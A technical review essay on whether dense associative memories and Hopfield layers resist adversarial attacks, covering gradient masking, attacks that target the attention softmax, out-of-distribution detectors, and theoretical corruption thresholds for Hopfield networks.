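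Since 2020, many researchers have used AutoAttack, a package of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and a third looks for the nearest decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients; it makes random changes to square patches and keeps those that help. An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced the package, tested more than 50 models and, for nearly all of them, found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. AutoAttack is still a common choice, for example in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

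AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small image-cleaning network in front of a trained classifier and trained only the new network, for at most one pass through the data and at a tiny learning rate. The combined model had no randomness, rounding or component known for flattening gradients. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, one such model kept 88% of images correct under PGD and 75% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks. Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 1%, and PGD reduced it to 0% when the attacker computed gradients without the image-cleaning network.

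For a single network, adding the package's one gradient-free attack lowered accuracy from 75% to 1%. Boytsov and colleagues also combined three of these networks, after adversarial training of the classifiers, and picked among them at random for each query. The full set of attacks, including the gradient-free one, still left this combination with 90.8% accuracy, while images made against the classifiers without their front ends left it with 18.2%.

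Tramèr and colleagues had already concluded that no automatic procedure can replace an attack designed for a specific defence. They broke thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had already been tested against attacks designed for them. Two of the thirteen resemble the dense associative memory.

One defense keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A steep energy suppresses poorly matching memories in a similar but less abrupt way. The defense's accuracy fell from 50% to 0.16% when Tramèr and colleagues estimated gradients by averaging over 20,000 small random changes to the image. The other defense trains the network's outputs to lie close to fixed target values, as Krotov and Hopfield's cost function does. Its accuracy fell below 0.5% when the attack used the distance to those targets instead of the usual cross-entropy loss.

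### The 2017 experiments against the checks

Krotov and Hopfield did their experiments before most of these checks existed, but their results are detailed enough to apply some of them.

| Check | What the 2017 experiments show |
|---|---|
| An unlimited attack always succeeds | Passed: about 99% at every order, and the rest were digits the network already had wrong |
| White-box attacks beat transfer attacks | Passed on paper: 98.8% against at most 5.8% at order 30, but not at equal distances |
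| Success rises with the number of steps | Suggested by one plotted path, not measured across images |
| Iterative attacks beat one-step attacks | Not run |
| Random sampling finds nothing new | Not run |
| Success rises with the budget | Not run, since there was no budget |
| Gradients have a usable size and match measured slopes | Not run |
| Gradient-free attacks do no better | Not run |
| The attack suits the classifier | Partly: it used the training cost and normalised steps, but went through the tanh |

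The networks failed none of the checks, mainly because Krotov and Hopfield ran so few of them. The most informative result is the success of the unlimited attack, which rules out the total loss of gradients that Brendel and Bethge found, at least for this attack and nearly all of the test digits. But it doesn't show whether the attack took a direct path. An attack that takes an indirect path can still succeed if nobody limits the size of the perturbation, but under a fixed budget it could fail, and the network would then be counted as robust.

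Masked gradients also can't explain why adversarial images made with the order-2 network failed to fool the order-30 network, because making those images didn't involve the order-30 network's gradients. If anything, the failure is slight evidence against masking, because a network with masked gradients still has adversarial examples nearby, and images made with another network will often fool it. The evidence is only slight because the order-2 images were such a weak attack.

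Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no AutoAttack, decision-based or fixed-budget test of the original classifier. Some theorists still treat its robustness as a fact that needs explaining, as *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) does.

AutoAttack could give misleading results on the unmodified classifier, because a saturated tanh can also defeat Square Attack. If all ten outputs are exactly ±1, a small random change leaves them the same, so the search gets no information about which changes help. The attacks should therefore use the inputs to the tanh, computed in double precision with every overlap divided by the largest. A decision-based attack would also be useful, because it needs only the predicted label.

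The classifier has only about 1.6 million weights, so all of this would take little compute. The certificate for finite orders could then give a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, to go with the upper bound from attacks. If the certified distance at order 30 exceeded the distance at which attacks succeed at order 2 for most test digits, the order-30 network would be provably harder to fool. Attributing the difference to the steep energy would also require training both networks with the same loss function.

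## From 2020: Hopfield layers in deep networks and what retrieval protects

The 2017 classifier compares raw pixels with its memories and updates ten class neurons once. Many later networks instead use a dense associative memory as one layer among many, so it works on features that other layers have computed. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues presented the best-known version of this layer in *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need*, where they also repeated the robustness claim.

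### The softmax update

The state $s$ is now a list of $d$ real numbers, and the $K$ memory vectors form the columns of a matrix $X$. The energy is

$$E(s)=-\frac1\beta\log\sum_{\mu=1}^{K}e^{\beta\,\xi^\mu\cdot s}+\frac12\|s\|_2^2+\text{constant}.$$

The first part, a log-sum-exp, is a smooth version of the maximum. Apart from the minus sign, it exceeds the largest overlap by at most $(\log K)/\beta$. If all the memories have the same length and $\beta$ is large, the energy is close to half the squared distance from the state to the nearest memory, up to a constant. The quadratic term stops a continuous state from lowering its energy indefinitely by growing.

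The update replaces the state with a weighted average of the memories:

$$s^{\text{new}}=Xp,\qquad p=\operatorname{softmax}(\beta X^{\mathsf T}s),\qquad p_\mu=\frac{e^{\beta\,\xi^\mu\cdot s}}{\sum_\nu e^{\beta\,\xi^\nu\cdot s}} .$$

Ramsauer and colleagues proved that repeated updates make the energy converge to its value at a stationary point. Depending on the memories and on $\beta$, the state can settle close to one memory, at the average of a group of similar memories (a "metastable state"), or near the average of all of them.

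Accurate retrieval requires a memory to stand apart from the others. Its separation is the gap between its overlap with itself and its largest overlap with any other memory:

$$\Delta_\mu=\xi^\mu\cdot\xi^\mu-\max_{\nu\ne\mu}\,\xi^\mu\cdot\xi^\nu .$$

Let $M$ be the length of the longest memory, and let $r$ be the distance from $\xi^\mu$ to the starting state or to the nearby fixed point, whichever is larger. One update then multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most

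$$2\beta K(K-1)M^2\,e^{-\beta(\Delta_\mu-2Mr)} .$$

This is a worst-case guarantee, since it holds for every starting state within $r$, but it can be weak. For two memories of length 1 at right angles, with $\beta=20$, one update from a starting distance of 0.1 leaves less than a hundred-thousandth of the error. Beyond about 0.39, the factor exceeds 1 and no longer guarantees that an update reduces the error, although every state within about 0.71 of one memory is still closer to it than to the other. With a thousand such memories, the factor exceeds 1 beyond about 0.06.

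Retrieval can fail altogether when memories are similar. If two memories of length 1 have an inner product of 0.9, a query identical to the first retrieves a blend of 88% of the first and 12% of the second. Further updates slowly move the blend to the average of the two memories.

### Attention and the borrowed claim

The softmax update has the same form as attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different parts of their input. Attention compares a query with a set of keys, turns the overlaps into softmax weights and returns a weighted sum of values. If the query is the state, the keys and values are both the memories, and $\beta=1/\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, the two formulas are identical. Dehghani points out two ways in which transformers differ from Hopfield retrieval. They usually compute values separately from keys, so the output need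 not lower the energy, and they run through a fixed stack of different layers instead of repeating one update until the state settles.

Ramsauer and colleagues write in their introduction that the energy function of modern Hopfield networks "makes them robust against adversarial attacks", citing the 2018 journal version of Krotov and Hopfield's paper. Strictly, the sentence refers to the earlier networks with power-law energies, but the new layer has the same name, and a reader could easily assume that it is robust too.

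The robustness reported for the 2017 network might not carry over to the Hopfield layer. The 2017 network held its pixels fixed, raised overlaps to a power, and trained its memories with an unusually steep cost function, while the Hopfield layer updates its whole state, uses an exponential, and learns from the surrounding network's cost function. Crediting the energy function with robustness also goes beyond the original finding, which concerned transfer between four MNIST networks. Krotov and Hopfield had concluded that other parts of the training must matter too. The abstract of *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need* lists applications to immune-system data, drug design, small tabular data sets and problems in which one label covers a whole set of items, none of which is a test against adversarial examples.

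### What one update does to a small change

The layer's mathematics does show directly how a small change in the query affects the new state, which is a narrower question. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one, and its norm is the largest factor by which an update can stretch a very small change.

Write $z=\beta X^{\mathsf T}s$ for the inputs to the softmax. Raising $z_\nu$ raises $p_\nu$ and lowers the other weights, with derivatives $\partial p_\mu/\partial z_\nu=p_\mu(\delta_{\mu\nu}-p_\nu)$, where $\delta_{\mu\nu}$ is 1 if the indices match and 0 otherwise. As a matrix this is $\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^{\mathsf T}$. The chain rule adds $\beta X^{\mathsf T}$ on the right, for the step from $s$ to $z$, and $X$ on the left, for the step from $p$ to the new state:

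$$J=\beta\,X\big(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^{\mathsf T}\big)X^{\mathsf T}.$$

Without the factor $\beta$, this is the covariance matrix of the memories when memory $\mu$ has probability $p_\mu$. If one memory has nearly all the probability, the covariance is close to zero and the update suppresses small changes. If two distant memories share the probability, the covariance is large.

For two memories of length 1 at right angles, the matrix simplifies to

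$$J=\beta\,p_1p_2\,(\xi^1-\xi^2)(\xi^1-\xi^2)^{\mathsf T},\qquad \|J\|_2=2\beta\,p_1p_2 .$$

Suppose $\beta=20$ and the query's overlap with the first memory is 0.5 larger than its overlap with the second. The second memory's weight is then $1/(1+e^{10})$, or about 0.000045, and the norm is about 0.002, so the update shrinks a small change at least 500-fold. If the two overlaps are equal, both weights are ½ and the norm is 10, so the update enlarges a small change along the line between the memories tenfold.

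The norm crosses 1 at an overlap difference of 0.18, which is a distance of 0.13 from the tie. Raising $\beta$ strengthens both effects. At $\beta=40$, the norm at an overlap difference of 0.5 falls below one millionth, and the norm at the tie doubles to 20.

In this example, each update changes the difference $g$ between the two overlaps to $\tanh(\beta g/2) = \tanh(10g)$. A difference of 0.01 becomes 0.10, then 0.76, then almost exactly 1. Three updates therefore turn a query that is almost equally similar to both memories into a nearly exact copy of one of them, and a starting difference of −0.01 would have produced the other.

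The exact tie is an unstable fixed point. Beise (2026) proved in *On Unstable Fixed Points in Modern Continuous Hopfield Networks* that such points must occur under natural geometric conditions on the memories. They are associated with the edges and higher-dimensional faces of the solid whose corners are the memories. A designer whose memories meet those conditions therefore can't remove every place where retrieval amplifies small changes. The practical issue is how close real queries come to such places.

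### Behind an encoder

Most Hopfield layers in image classifiers would receive their queries from an encoder, an ordinary network that turns pixels into features. An attacker changes the pixels, but the basins of attraction are in feature space.

In the two-memory example, a query with an overlap lead of 0.5 is 0.35 from the tie. If the encoder never stretches a change by more than a factor $L$, the attacker needs a pixel change of at least $0.35/L$, which is 0.35 for $L=1$. If the encoder can stretch a change fivefold in the required direction, 0.07 is enough. A Hopfield layer does not change the encoder before it, and once the query has crossed the tie, retrieval replaces the borderline feature vector with an exact copy of the wrong memory.

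The layer can still protect later layers. Inside a basin, small changes to its input hardly move its output, so an attacker can't use them to exploit weaknesses in later layers. A skip connection, which adds the layer's input to its output, removes this protection. Ramsauer and colleagues note that transformers use this form of Hopfield layer. The skip connection changes the Jacobian from $J$ to $I+J$. Deep inside a basin, $J$ is almost zero, so a small change passes through almost unchanged.

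Robustness also depends on where the stored patterns come from. In Hopfield pooling, the queries are learned and fixed, while the stored patterns come from the input, so an attacker who alters the input also alters the stored patterns and moves their basins. In a layer whose stored patterns are learned and fixed, altering the input doesn't move the basins.

An attack on attention layers suggests how fragile the junction between encoder and retrieval can be. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) attacked DETR, an object detector in which attention layers follow a convolutional network. They pasted a small visible patch into each of 100 photographs and chose its pixels freely. In one version of DETR, a patch covering less than 0.64% of the image lowered the detection score from 54 to 32 out of 100 when the attack used the detector's ordinary loss. A patch designed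 only to misdirect the first attention layer lowered it to 2. On a version with a smaller convolutional network, the same method lowered the score only to 30, slightly below the 35 reached with the ordinary attack.

### When retrieval saturates

Many retrieval steps can make a network look robust only because its gradients vanish. From the same overlap lead of 0.5, the first update multiplies a small change by 0.0018, and each later one by about $8\times10^{-8}$. After seven updates the product is about $6\times10^{-46}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. An attack that differentiates through all seven would get a zero gradient, although the tie is still 0.35 away. This is gradient masking by saturation, as with the tanh of the 2017 classifier.

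The remedy is to aim at the overlaps before the softmax. An attacker can follow the gradient of

$$\xi^{b}\cdot\phi(v)-\xi^{a}\cdot\phi(v),$$

where $\phi(v)$ is the encoded image, $\xi^a$ is the memory it now retrieves and $\xi^b$ is a memory that leads to another label. No softmax appears in this expression, so only the encoder can flatten its gradient. With two memories of equal length, retrieval never changes which overlap is ahead, and reversing the order is enough. With many memories, groups can merge into metastable states, so the attacker should try several targets and test every image on the unmodified network with all its retrieval steps. Lowering $\beta$ or using fewer updates while computing the gradient, but not while testing, is another option.

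Attention is a realistic test of this approach because it uses the same softmax. Lovisotto and colleagues split the gradient of an attention layer into one part that passes through the attention weights and another that passes through the values. In the vision transformers they examined, the first part was typically about a twentieth the size of the second, so ordinary gradient attacks treat the attention weights almost as constants. Their attack, Attention-Fool, adds a loss that rewards large pre-softmax overlaps between the queries and the key of an adversarial patch.

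They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a 16-by-16-pixel patch in one corner. The table gives the percentage of images that each network still classified correctly. The Attention-Fool results are for the version aimed at the query that gathers evidence for the label.

| Network and image width | Clean | Random search, no gradients | Loss on weights after the softmax | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss plus Attention-Fool |
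|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, 224 pixels | 85.0 | 49.8 | 17.5 | 13.5 | 2.6 |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 86.4 | 65.9 | 47.8 | 31.2 | 13.0 |
| DeiT-B, 224 pixels | 82.0 | 57.3 | 52.9 | 36.0 | 33.7 |

A loss defined after the softmax did worse than the ordinary loss, as expected if saturation is the obstacle. The gradient-free attack was the weakest, so its failure would have been poor evidence of robustness. The gain from Attention-Fool was large for the ViT networks and small for DeiT-B, a transformer of the same general design. Adding momentum, which averages the gradient over successive steps, brought the three networks down to 0.1%, 1.9% and 13.1%.

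These results show that a saturated softmax can keep standard attacks from finding a weakness in trained networks, and that a loss on the raw overlaps can reveal it. They don't measure the robustness of a Hopfield layer, because the patches are visible and change the keys as well as the queries. An attacker couldn't change the keys if they were fixed memories.

### What has been measured

Searches of the research literature up to December 2026 found no white-box attacks on networks built around a Hopfield layer or Hopfield pooling, or on energy-based transformers, whose computation lowers an explicit energy. The closest published experiments test random corruption or attack a different kind of network.

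Sargolzaei and Rueda (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Data Handling and Corruption Resistance via Modern Hopfield Networks*, put Hopfield pooling in front of an MNIST classifier. They trained the pooling layer to remove Gaussian noise from digits. At test time, the classifier labelled both the original image and the cleaned one, and the system kept the label with the higher confidence. They tested this on MNIST-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the 10,000 test digits.

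Average accuracy rose from 75.9% to 89.8%, while accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.0% to 98.9%. Fog, glass blur and motion blur accounted for about 85% of the total gain. Accuracy on foggy digits rose from 14% to 97%, but accuracy on shifted digits fell from 47% to 44%. A convolutional denoising network trained on the same task barely helped, which Sargolzaei and Rueda took as evidence for the associative memory.

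The comparison leaves some doubt about what the memory contributed. The layer's listed input size is 784, the length of a whole image. If each image entered as a single vector, the pooling layer had only one stored pattern. The softmax would then give that pattern a weight of 1 at any $\beta$. Memories would not compete, and the learned transformations around the softmax would do the cleaning.

None of the corruptions is adversarial, and an attacker could easily exploit the confidence rule. Suppose an altered 3 makes the classifier 99.9% confident of an 8, and the cleaned copy makes it 99% confident of a 3. The system outputs 8, even though the pooling layer has repaired the image. An attacker could therefore focus on making the classifier highly confident of the wrong digit when it reads the uncleaned image.

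In *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?*, Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024) attacked recurrent networks in which every layer feeds back to the one before and the whole network settles towards low energy. The networks were trained with equilibrium propagation, which compares the states in which a network settles with and without a nudge towards the right answer. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, these networks were more robust than transformers and comparable to adversarially trained networks, without losing clean accuracy. The tests included attacks based on queries as well as gradients, which lowers the risk that the apparent robustness comes entirely from gradients that are useless to the attacker. But feedback runs through the entire network, so there is no separate encoder in front of the retrieval, and the result is only weak evidence about a Hopfield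 layer added to an ordinary classifier.

### Unfamiliar inputs and attacked inputs

Researchers have tested Hopfield energies much more thoroughly for out-of-distribution detection, which means flagging inputs unlike the training data, than for adversarial robustness. An image that matches no memory should have a high energy. One method stores the features of each class's training images and scores a new image by the log-sum-exp of its overlaps with them. *Energy-based Hopfield Boosting for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes a simpler score, the inner product of the new image's features with the average features of its predicted class. The paper's own method, Hopfield Boosting, also trains on a separate set of unfamiliar images.

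Retrieval causes a problem for such detectors because it pulls every query, however strange, towards some memory. Moriai, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Lagrangian for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Modern Hopfield Networks*, followed the plain Hopfield energy over successive updates. By the fourth, it could hardly separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Their solution adds one more place to settle. The network returns the zero vector whenever

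$$\sum_{\mu=1}^{K}e^{\beta\,\xi^\mu\cdot s}<\gamma,$$

and otherwise updates as usual. At $s=0$ the sum is exactly $K$, so any $\gamma$ above $K$ makes the origin an attractor for queries that match nothing. A larger $\gamma$ rejects more images.

The tests used features from networks already trained on CIFAR-10, with nine other image collections as the unfamiliar data. The measure was the share of unfamiliar images that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. With ResNet18, a standard network, this share was 34.2% for a detector based on the classifier's confidence, 7.4% for the plain Hopfield energy and 5.9% for the new method. On CIFAR-100, with a different network, it was 35.7% for the plain energy and 35.3% for the new method, a difference well within the variation between runs. The benchmark scored each image without running any retrieval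 updates, so these results show how well the energy measures familiarity, not whether retrieval helps.

An attacker searches for a detector's mistakes, whereas a collection of unfamiliar photographs reveals only the mistakes that happen to occur. *TriScore* (2026), which proposes another detector, notes that an attacked image stays close to a familiar one while the classifier's response changes. An attacker may also alter an unfamiliar image until the detector accepts it. According to *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026), many detectors remain vulnerable to this.

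A strong attack may even make an image look unusually familiar. If it moves the features of a cat deep into the region of stored dog features, the overlap with the dog memories rises and the energy falls. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in tests of 16 detectors on attacked images. The tests didn't include the Hopfield scores, but they did include a closely related detector, the log-sum-exp of the classifier's ten or more class scores. Each class score is an inner product between the image's features and that class's weights, plus a constant. Apart from the constants, the detector is therefore a Hopfield energy with one memory per class and no quadratic term.

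Each detector's score is the chance that it rates an attacked image as stranger than a clean one, and guessing scores 50%. On ImageNet photographs altered by PGD with a budget of 4/255, the log-sum-exp detector scored 0.12%, meaning it rated the attacked images as more familiar almost every time. Against DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, it scored 64% on ImageNet and 85% on CIFAR-10. Results on images that barely cross a boundary, like those in the 2017 transfer experiment, therefore don't reliably predict how well a detector handles images pushed further.

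Two detectors based on a distance that accounts for correlations between features did much better against PGD on ImageNet, at 95% and 99.95%, but the second fell to 49% against DeepFool. All these attacks targeted only the classifier. An attacker who also targeted the detector could do more damage.

### How accounts in 2026 word the claim

Some writers still state the robustness claim with little qualification. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* describes dense Hopfield networks as robust in the prototype regime and vulnerable in the feature regime, and adds that Krotov and Hopfield observed attacks failing in the prototype regime. Adversarial images transferred from low-order networks did fail there, but the white-box attack did not.

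Pham's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, describes a different benefit, explaining that higher-order interactions reduce interference among memories and so reduce the false patterns that hamper recall. This claim concerns storage, and the capacity results support it far more directly than any experiment supports adversarial robustness.

Dehghani's tutorial has the most careful wording of the robustness claim. Dehghani links steep energies to low-energy states that fit more tightly around meaningful training patterns, but warns that the conclusion "should remain model-specific" and does not automatically extend to arbitrary networks with steep activations. The same caution applies to a softmax layer behind an encoder.

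## 2024–2026: theories of when a dense memory resists corruption

Since 2024, several theoretical papers have calculated how much corruption a dense associative memory can withstand. The experiments on digits and Hopfield layers measure how particular networks behave, but don't show why a steep energy should help. The theoretical papers study recurrent networks of ±1 neurons, in which every neuron can change and recall succeeds if the network ends on the right pattern. An attack replaces or flips entries of the starting state instead of changing every pixel slightly.

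### A teacher, a student and one hidden pattern

Thériault and Tantari (2024), in *Dense Hopfield networks in the teacher-student setting*, used a standard setup from statistical physics. The "teacher" is a network with a single random pattern, $\xi^*$, of $N$ entries. Running it at some temperature produces $M$ noisy examples, which are closer to the pattern when the temperature is low. The "student" is a second network that has to recover the pattern from these examples.

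By Bayes' rule, the probability of a candidate pattern $\xi$ given the examples is proportional to $e^{-\beta E(\xi)}$, where $E$ is the energy of a dense associative memory that stores the examples. The student's task therefore becomes recall, with the student's current guess as the state of that memory. Thériault and Tantari compare the examples to the memory vectors of Krotov and Hopfield's classifier, and the guess to an image whose label is missing.

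The student can recover the hidden pattern in two ways. Below a critical teacher temperature, every example lies close to the pattern, so the student only has to settle on one of them. This resembles the prototype regime. Above it, a typical example has almost no overlap with the pattern, but a large number of examples together still contain some information about it, so the student can recover the pattern by pooling them. This resembles the feature regime.

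The guess can fail in three ways. It may stay random because there are too few examples, freeze in a meaningless state created by interference among the examples, or settle on one noisy example unrelated to the pattern. The attack that Thériault and Tantari analysed causes the third kind of failure.

The starting state matters more at higher orders. At order 2, a student with enough examples can recover the hidden pattern starting from a random guess. At order 3 and above, the random state remains stable even where the hidden pattern is the better solution, and physicists conjecture that no practical algorithm can escape it. The student then needs to start from a partly correct copy of the pattern, which an attacker can tamper with.

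### How many entries the attacker must replace

The threshold applies to a teacher of order 2 and a student of even order $n\ge4$ (the paper writes $p$ for the order). The student runs at zero temperature, so its updates involve no randomness. The attacker chooses a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the true pattern's entries and replaces them with the corresponding entries of one stored example.

Two quantities describe the data. The amount is

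$$\alpha=\frac{M\,(n/2+1)!}{N^{n/2}},$$

and $\eta$ measures the quality. At order 4, $\eta=2\beta_*^2/(1-2\beta_*)^2$, where $\beta_*$ is the teacher's inverse temperature. It is zero when the examples are pure noise and grows without limit as $\beta_*$ approaches ½, the critical value. For instance, $\beta_*=0.25$ gives 0.5 and $\beta_*=0.4$ gives 8.

Let $q$ be the overlap of the student's state with the hidden pattern, and $m$ its overlap with the attacker's example. The pool of examples pushes each neuron towards the pattern with strength $\eta\alpha\,n\,q^{n-1}$. The single example pushes it towards its own value with strength $n\,m^{n-1}$. Where the two values differ, the stronger push wins, so the student recovers the pattern if

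$$m^{n-1}<\eta\alpha\,q^{n-1}.$$

A typical example is almost unrelated to the pattern. After the attack, the overlaps are therefore about $q=1-\varepsilon$ and $m=\varepsilon$, and the condition becomes

$$\varepsilon^{n-1}<\eta\alpha\,(1-\varepsilon)^{n-1}.$$

Taking the root of order $n-1$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the largest attack that the student survives:

$$\varepsilon^*=\frac{(\eta\alpha)^{1/(n-1)}}{(\eta\alpha)^{1/(n-1)}+1}.$$

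At order 4, values of $\eta\alpha$ of 1/8, 1 and 8 give thresholds of 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. Raising the threshold from 1/3 to 1/2, or from 1/2 to 2/3, takes eight times as much data of the same quality, and reaching 3/4 would take 27 times as much as reaching 1/2.

An unrelated example agrees with the pattern in about half its entries, so replacing an entry of the pattern with the example's changes it about half the time. At a threshold of 1/2, the attacker has therefore changed about a quarter of the bits.

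Random replacement does far less harm, because it gives the state an overlap of only about $1/\sqrt N$ with any one example. In the limit of a very large network, the student recovers the pattern even if most entries are random.

Thériault and Tantari checked the formula in simulations at order 4 with 1,024 neurons and $\eta=1$, averaging over 100 recovery attempts. At this size, $\alpha=1$ corresponds to about 175,000 examples. The predicted threshold matched the simulations well when the attacker used an example that overlapped little with the pattern, and fairly well when the attacker used the example that overlapped most.

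### More data and higher order

Extra data helps because each new example adds a weak push towards the hidden pattern, while the attacker still relies on a single example. Thériault and Tantari suggest that a similar effect might explain why larger neural networks are often more robust, since the stored examples correspond to a network's weights. They propose checking whether attacks on ordinary networks also rely on only a few weights.

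The effect of the order is less clear. If $\eta\alpha$ stays fixed, a higher order moves the threshold towards 1/2 from either side. As the order increases from 4 to 30, the threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.52 at $\eta\alpha=8$ and rises from 0.33 to 0.48 at $\eta\alpha=1/8$.

But $\alpha$ depends on the order. With 1,024 neurons, reaching $\alpha=1$ takes about 175,000 examples at order 4 and 45 million at order 6. An order-6 student with 175,000 examples would have an $\alpha$ of 1/256. If $\eta$ stayed at 1, the threshold would fall from 0.50 at order 4 to about 0.25 at order 6. In the pooling regime, a steeper energy therefore needs much more data to give the same protection.

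A higher-order student tolerates noisier training data. At order 4, recovery remains possible even when the teacher's temperature grows like $\sqrt N$, but the number of examples must then grow like $N^3$. This result concerns noise in the stored examples, not corruption of the input.

### Why the prototype regime looks robust

The attack succeeds because the stored example is a poor approximation of the pattern. In the prototype regime, every example is a good approximation, so an attacker who drives the state to an example also drives it close to the pattern. Thériault and Tantari therefore call this regime robust "by definition". They say this is why Krotov and Hopfield's networks resisted attacks in the prototype regime but not in the feature regime.

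The argument works for a model of a single pattern, where every memory is an example of that pattern and none is a wrong answer. A digit classifier also contains prototypes of other digits. The argument doesn't cover the attacker's best option, which is to use features of those other digits, for example by adding parts of a 9 to a 4 so that it is classified as a 9.

A second pattern changes the result. Suppose the memory holds equally many near-perfect examples of two unrelated patterns, A and B. Replacing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of A's entries with B's gives overlaps of about $1-\varepsilon$ with A and $\varepsilon$ with B. The state goes to B once $\varepsilon$ passes 1/2, whatever the order, just as the boundary between two memories did not move in the earlier example. The prototype regime therefore also has a limited margin, which is again smaller when the prototypes are similar. If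 A and B have an overlap of 0.8, changing about 39 of A's 784 black or white pixels to match B produces a tie.

A second pattern would probably also limit how much data helps in the feature regime. If a second pool of examples pushed towards B as strongly as the first pushes towards A, an attacker could copy entries from B. The two pools would then cancel at $\varepsilon=1/2$ regardless of their size, even where the one-pattern formula gives 2/3 or more.

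Thériault and Tantari acknowledge that a fuller account of misclassification needs a teacher with at least two patterns. Their model also has no class labels. The formula is an upper limit on worst-case robustness because it describes a single attack, and an attacker who combined several examples, or used the network's weights to choose which entries to change, might need fewer changes.

The energy also differs slightly from Krotov and Hopfield's 2016 energy. Raising an overlap to the fourth power produces products in which the same neuron appears more than once, and the theory omits these. Thériault and Tantari show that the omission is harmless when the state closely matches a few memories. It matters when the state has tiny overlaps with many memories. Pooling relies on such overlaps, so the exact threshold may not hold for the 2016 energy.

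Thériault's 2026 thesis, *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, repeats the formula, the simulations and the caveat about the single pattern. It does make progress on the case of several patterns in restricted Boltzmann machines, two-layer networks closely related to Hopfield networks. If the teacher's patterns are unrelated, a student with one hidden unit per pattern learns each of them as well as it would learn that pattern alone. A similar result for dense associative memories would strengthen the two-pool argument above, though prototypes of handwritten digits are clearly related to one another.

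### A guarantee for finite networks

Thériault and Tantari's formula describes very large networks. Gaikwad (2026), in *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory*, looked for guarantees that hold for finite networks and for patterns that need not be random. The network has $N$ neurons and order $n$, and $p$ is now the number of stored patterns. In each round, an adversary flips up to $\rho N$ correct bits, and then every neuron updates once in random order (one sweep).

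The main theorem states that the network still recovers the target pattern if

$$\rho<\frac12\left(\frac1n-\frac{2(n-1)\,p}{N^{n-1}}\right).$$

The expression in brackets, $c$, is a repair rate. If $W$ bits are wrong at the start of a round, the adversary raises the number to at most $W+\rho N$, and the sweep then repairs at least a fraction $c$ of them on average, leaving at most $(1-c)(W+\rho N)$. Over many rounds, the error count settles at or below $(1-c)\rho N/c$, and the network is safe as long as the errors never push the state out of the target's basin of attraction.

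With few patterns, the second term is negligible and the bound is $1/(2n)$. This allows the adversary to flip 16.7% of the bits per sweep at order 3, but only 1.7% at order 30. Storing more patterns lowers the bound. At order 3, it reaches zero at $N^2/12$ patterns, or about 21,000 for 500 neurons.

The theorem gives a lower bound on the corruption a network can withstand, and that bound can fall because the proof gets weaker, so a lower bound at order 30 doesn't show that the network is ten times as fragile as one of order 3. In a network storing two unrelated patterns, if fewer than a quarter of the bits are wrong, the target's overlap is above ½ and the rival's is below ½, so every neuron that updates moves towards the target at either order. The real tolerance, starting from an intact pattern, is 25% in both cases.

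Gaikwad's appendix supports the same reading. Under a stronger condition on interference, a single sweep corrects every wrong bit, regardless of update order. The factor $1/n$ appears only when the proof does not assume that condition.

### Testing the separation assumption

The theorem assumes that the patterns are well separated. For some $\gamma$ and $b<\gamma$, any state whose overlap with the target is at least $\gamma$ must have an overlap of at most $b$ with every other pattern.

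An attacker can test this assumption by starting from the target and flipping only bits in which an unrelated rival differs from it. When the overlap with the target has fallen to $\gamma$, the overlap with the rival has risen to $1-\gamma$. The assumption then requires $1-\gamma<\gamma$, so $\gamma$ must be above ½. If the two patterns already have an overlap of $q$, $\gamma$ must be above $(1+q)/2$. The guarantee therefore applies only if no more than about a quarter of the bits are wrong.

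For random patterns, however, Gaikwad argues in an appendix that the assumption holds with high probability for any fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, with rival overlaps that shrink towards zero as the network grows. The proof treats the state as independent of the rival patterns, which is reasonable for random noise. But an adversary chooses the state after seeing the patterns, and the flipping test then produces a rival overlap of $1-\gamma$ at any network size.

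The bound is also too large. The appendix derives a stricter limit, $c(1-\gamma)/2$, but then returns to $c/2$ without a convincing reason. Even the stricter limit fails for some starting states. One counterexample uses two unrelated patterns at order 3 with $\gamma=0.6$ and starts from the target with 20% of its bits changed to match the rival. The overlaps are then 0.6 and 0.4, which the assumption permits. Because the adversary moves first, flipping another 5% of the bits creates a tie, and flipping slightly more sends the state to the rival. The stated theorem would allow 16.7%, and the stricter version 6.7%.

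A guarantee of this kind is still possible, but only if the starting state is far enough inside the basin that the first attack can't push it out.

### What the simulations found

Gaikwad's experiments all used order 3. The adversarial tests started from a state with an overlap of 0.6, meaning 20% of its bits were wrong, and then applied ten rounds of attack. Each entry in the last column comes from 80 trials per attack size.

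| Neurons | Patterns | Bound in the theorem | Attack size at which about half the trials failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,250 | 15.7% | 16% |
| 500 | 2,500 | 14.7% | 14% |
| 500 | 5,000 | 12.7% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 15.7% | 18% |

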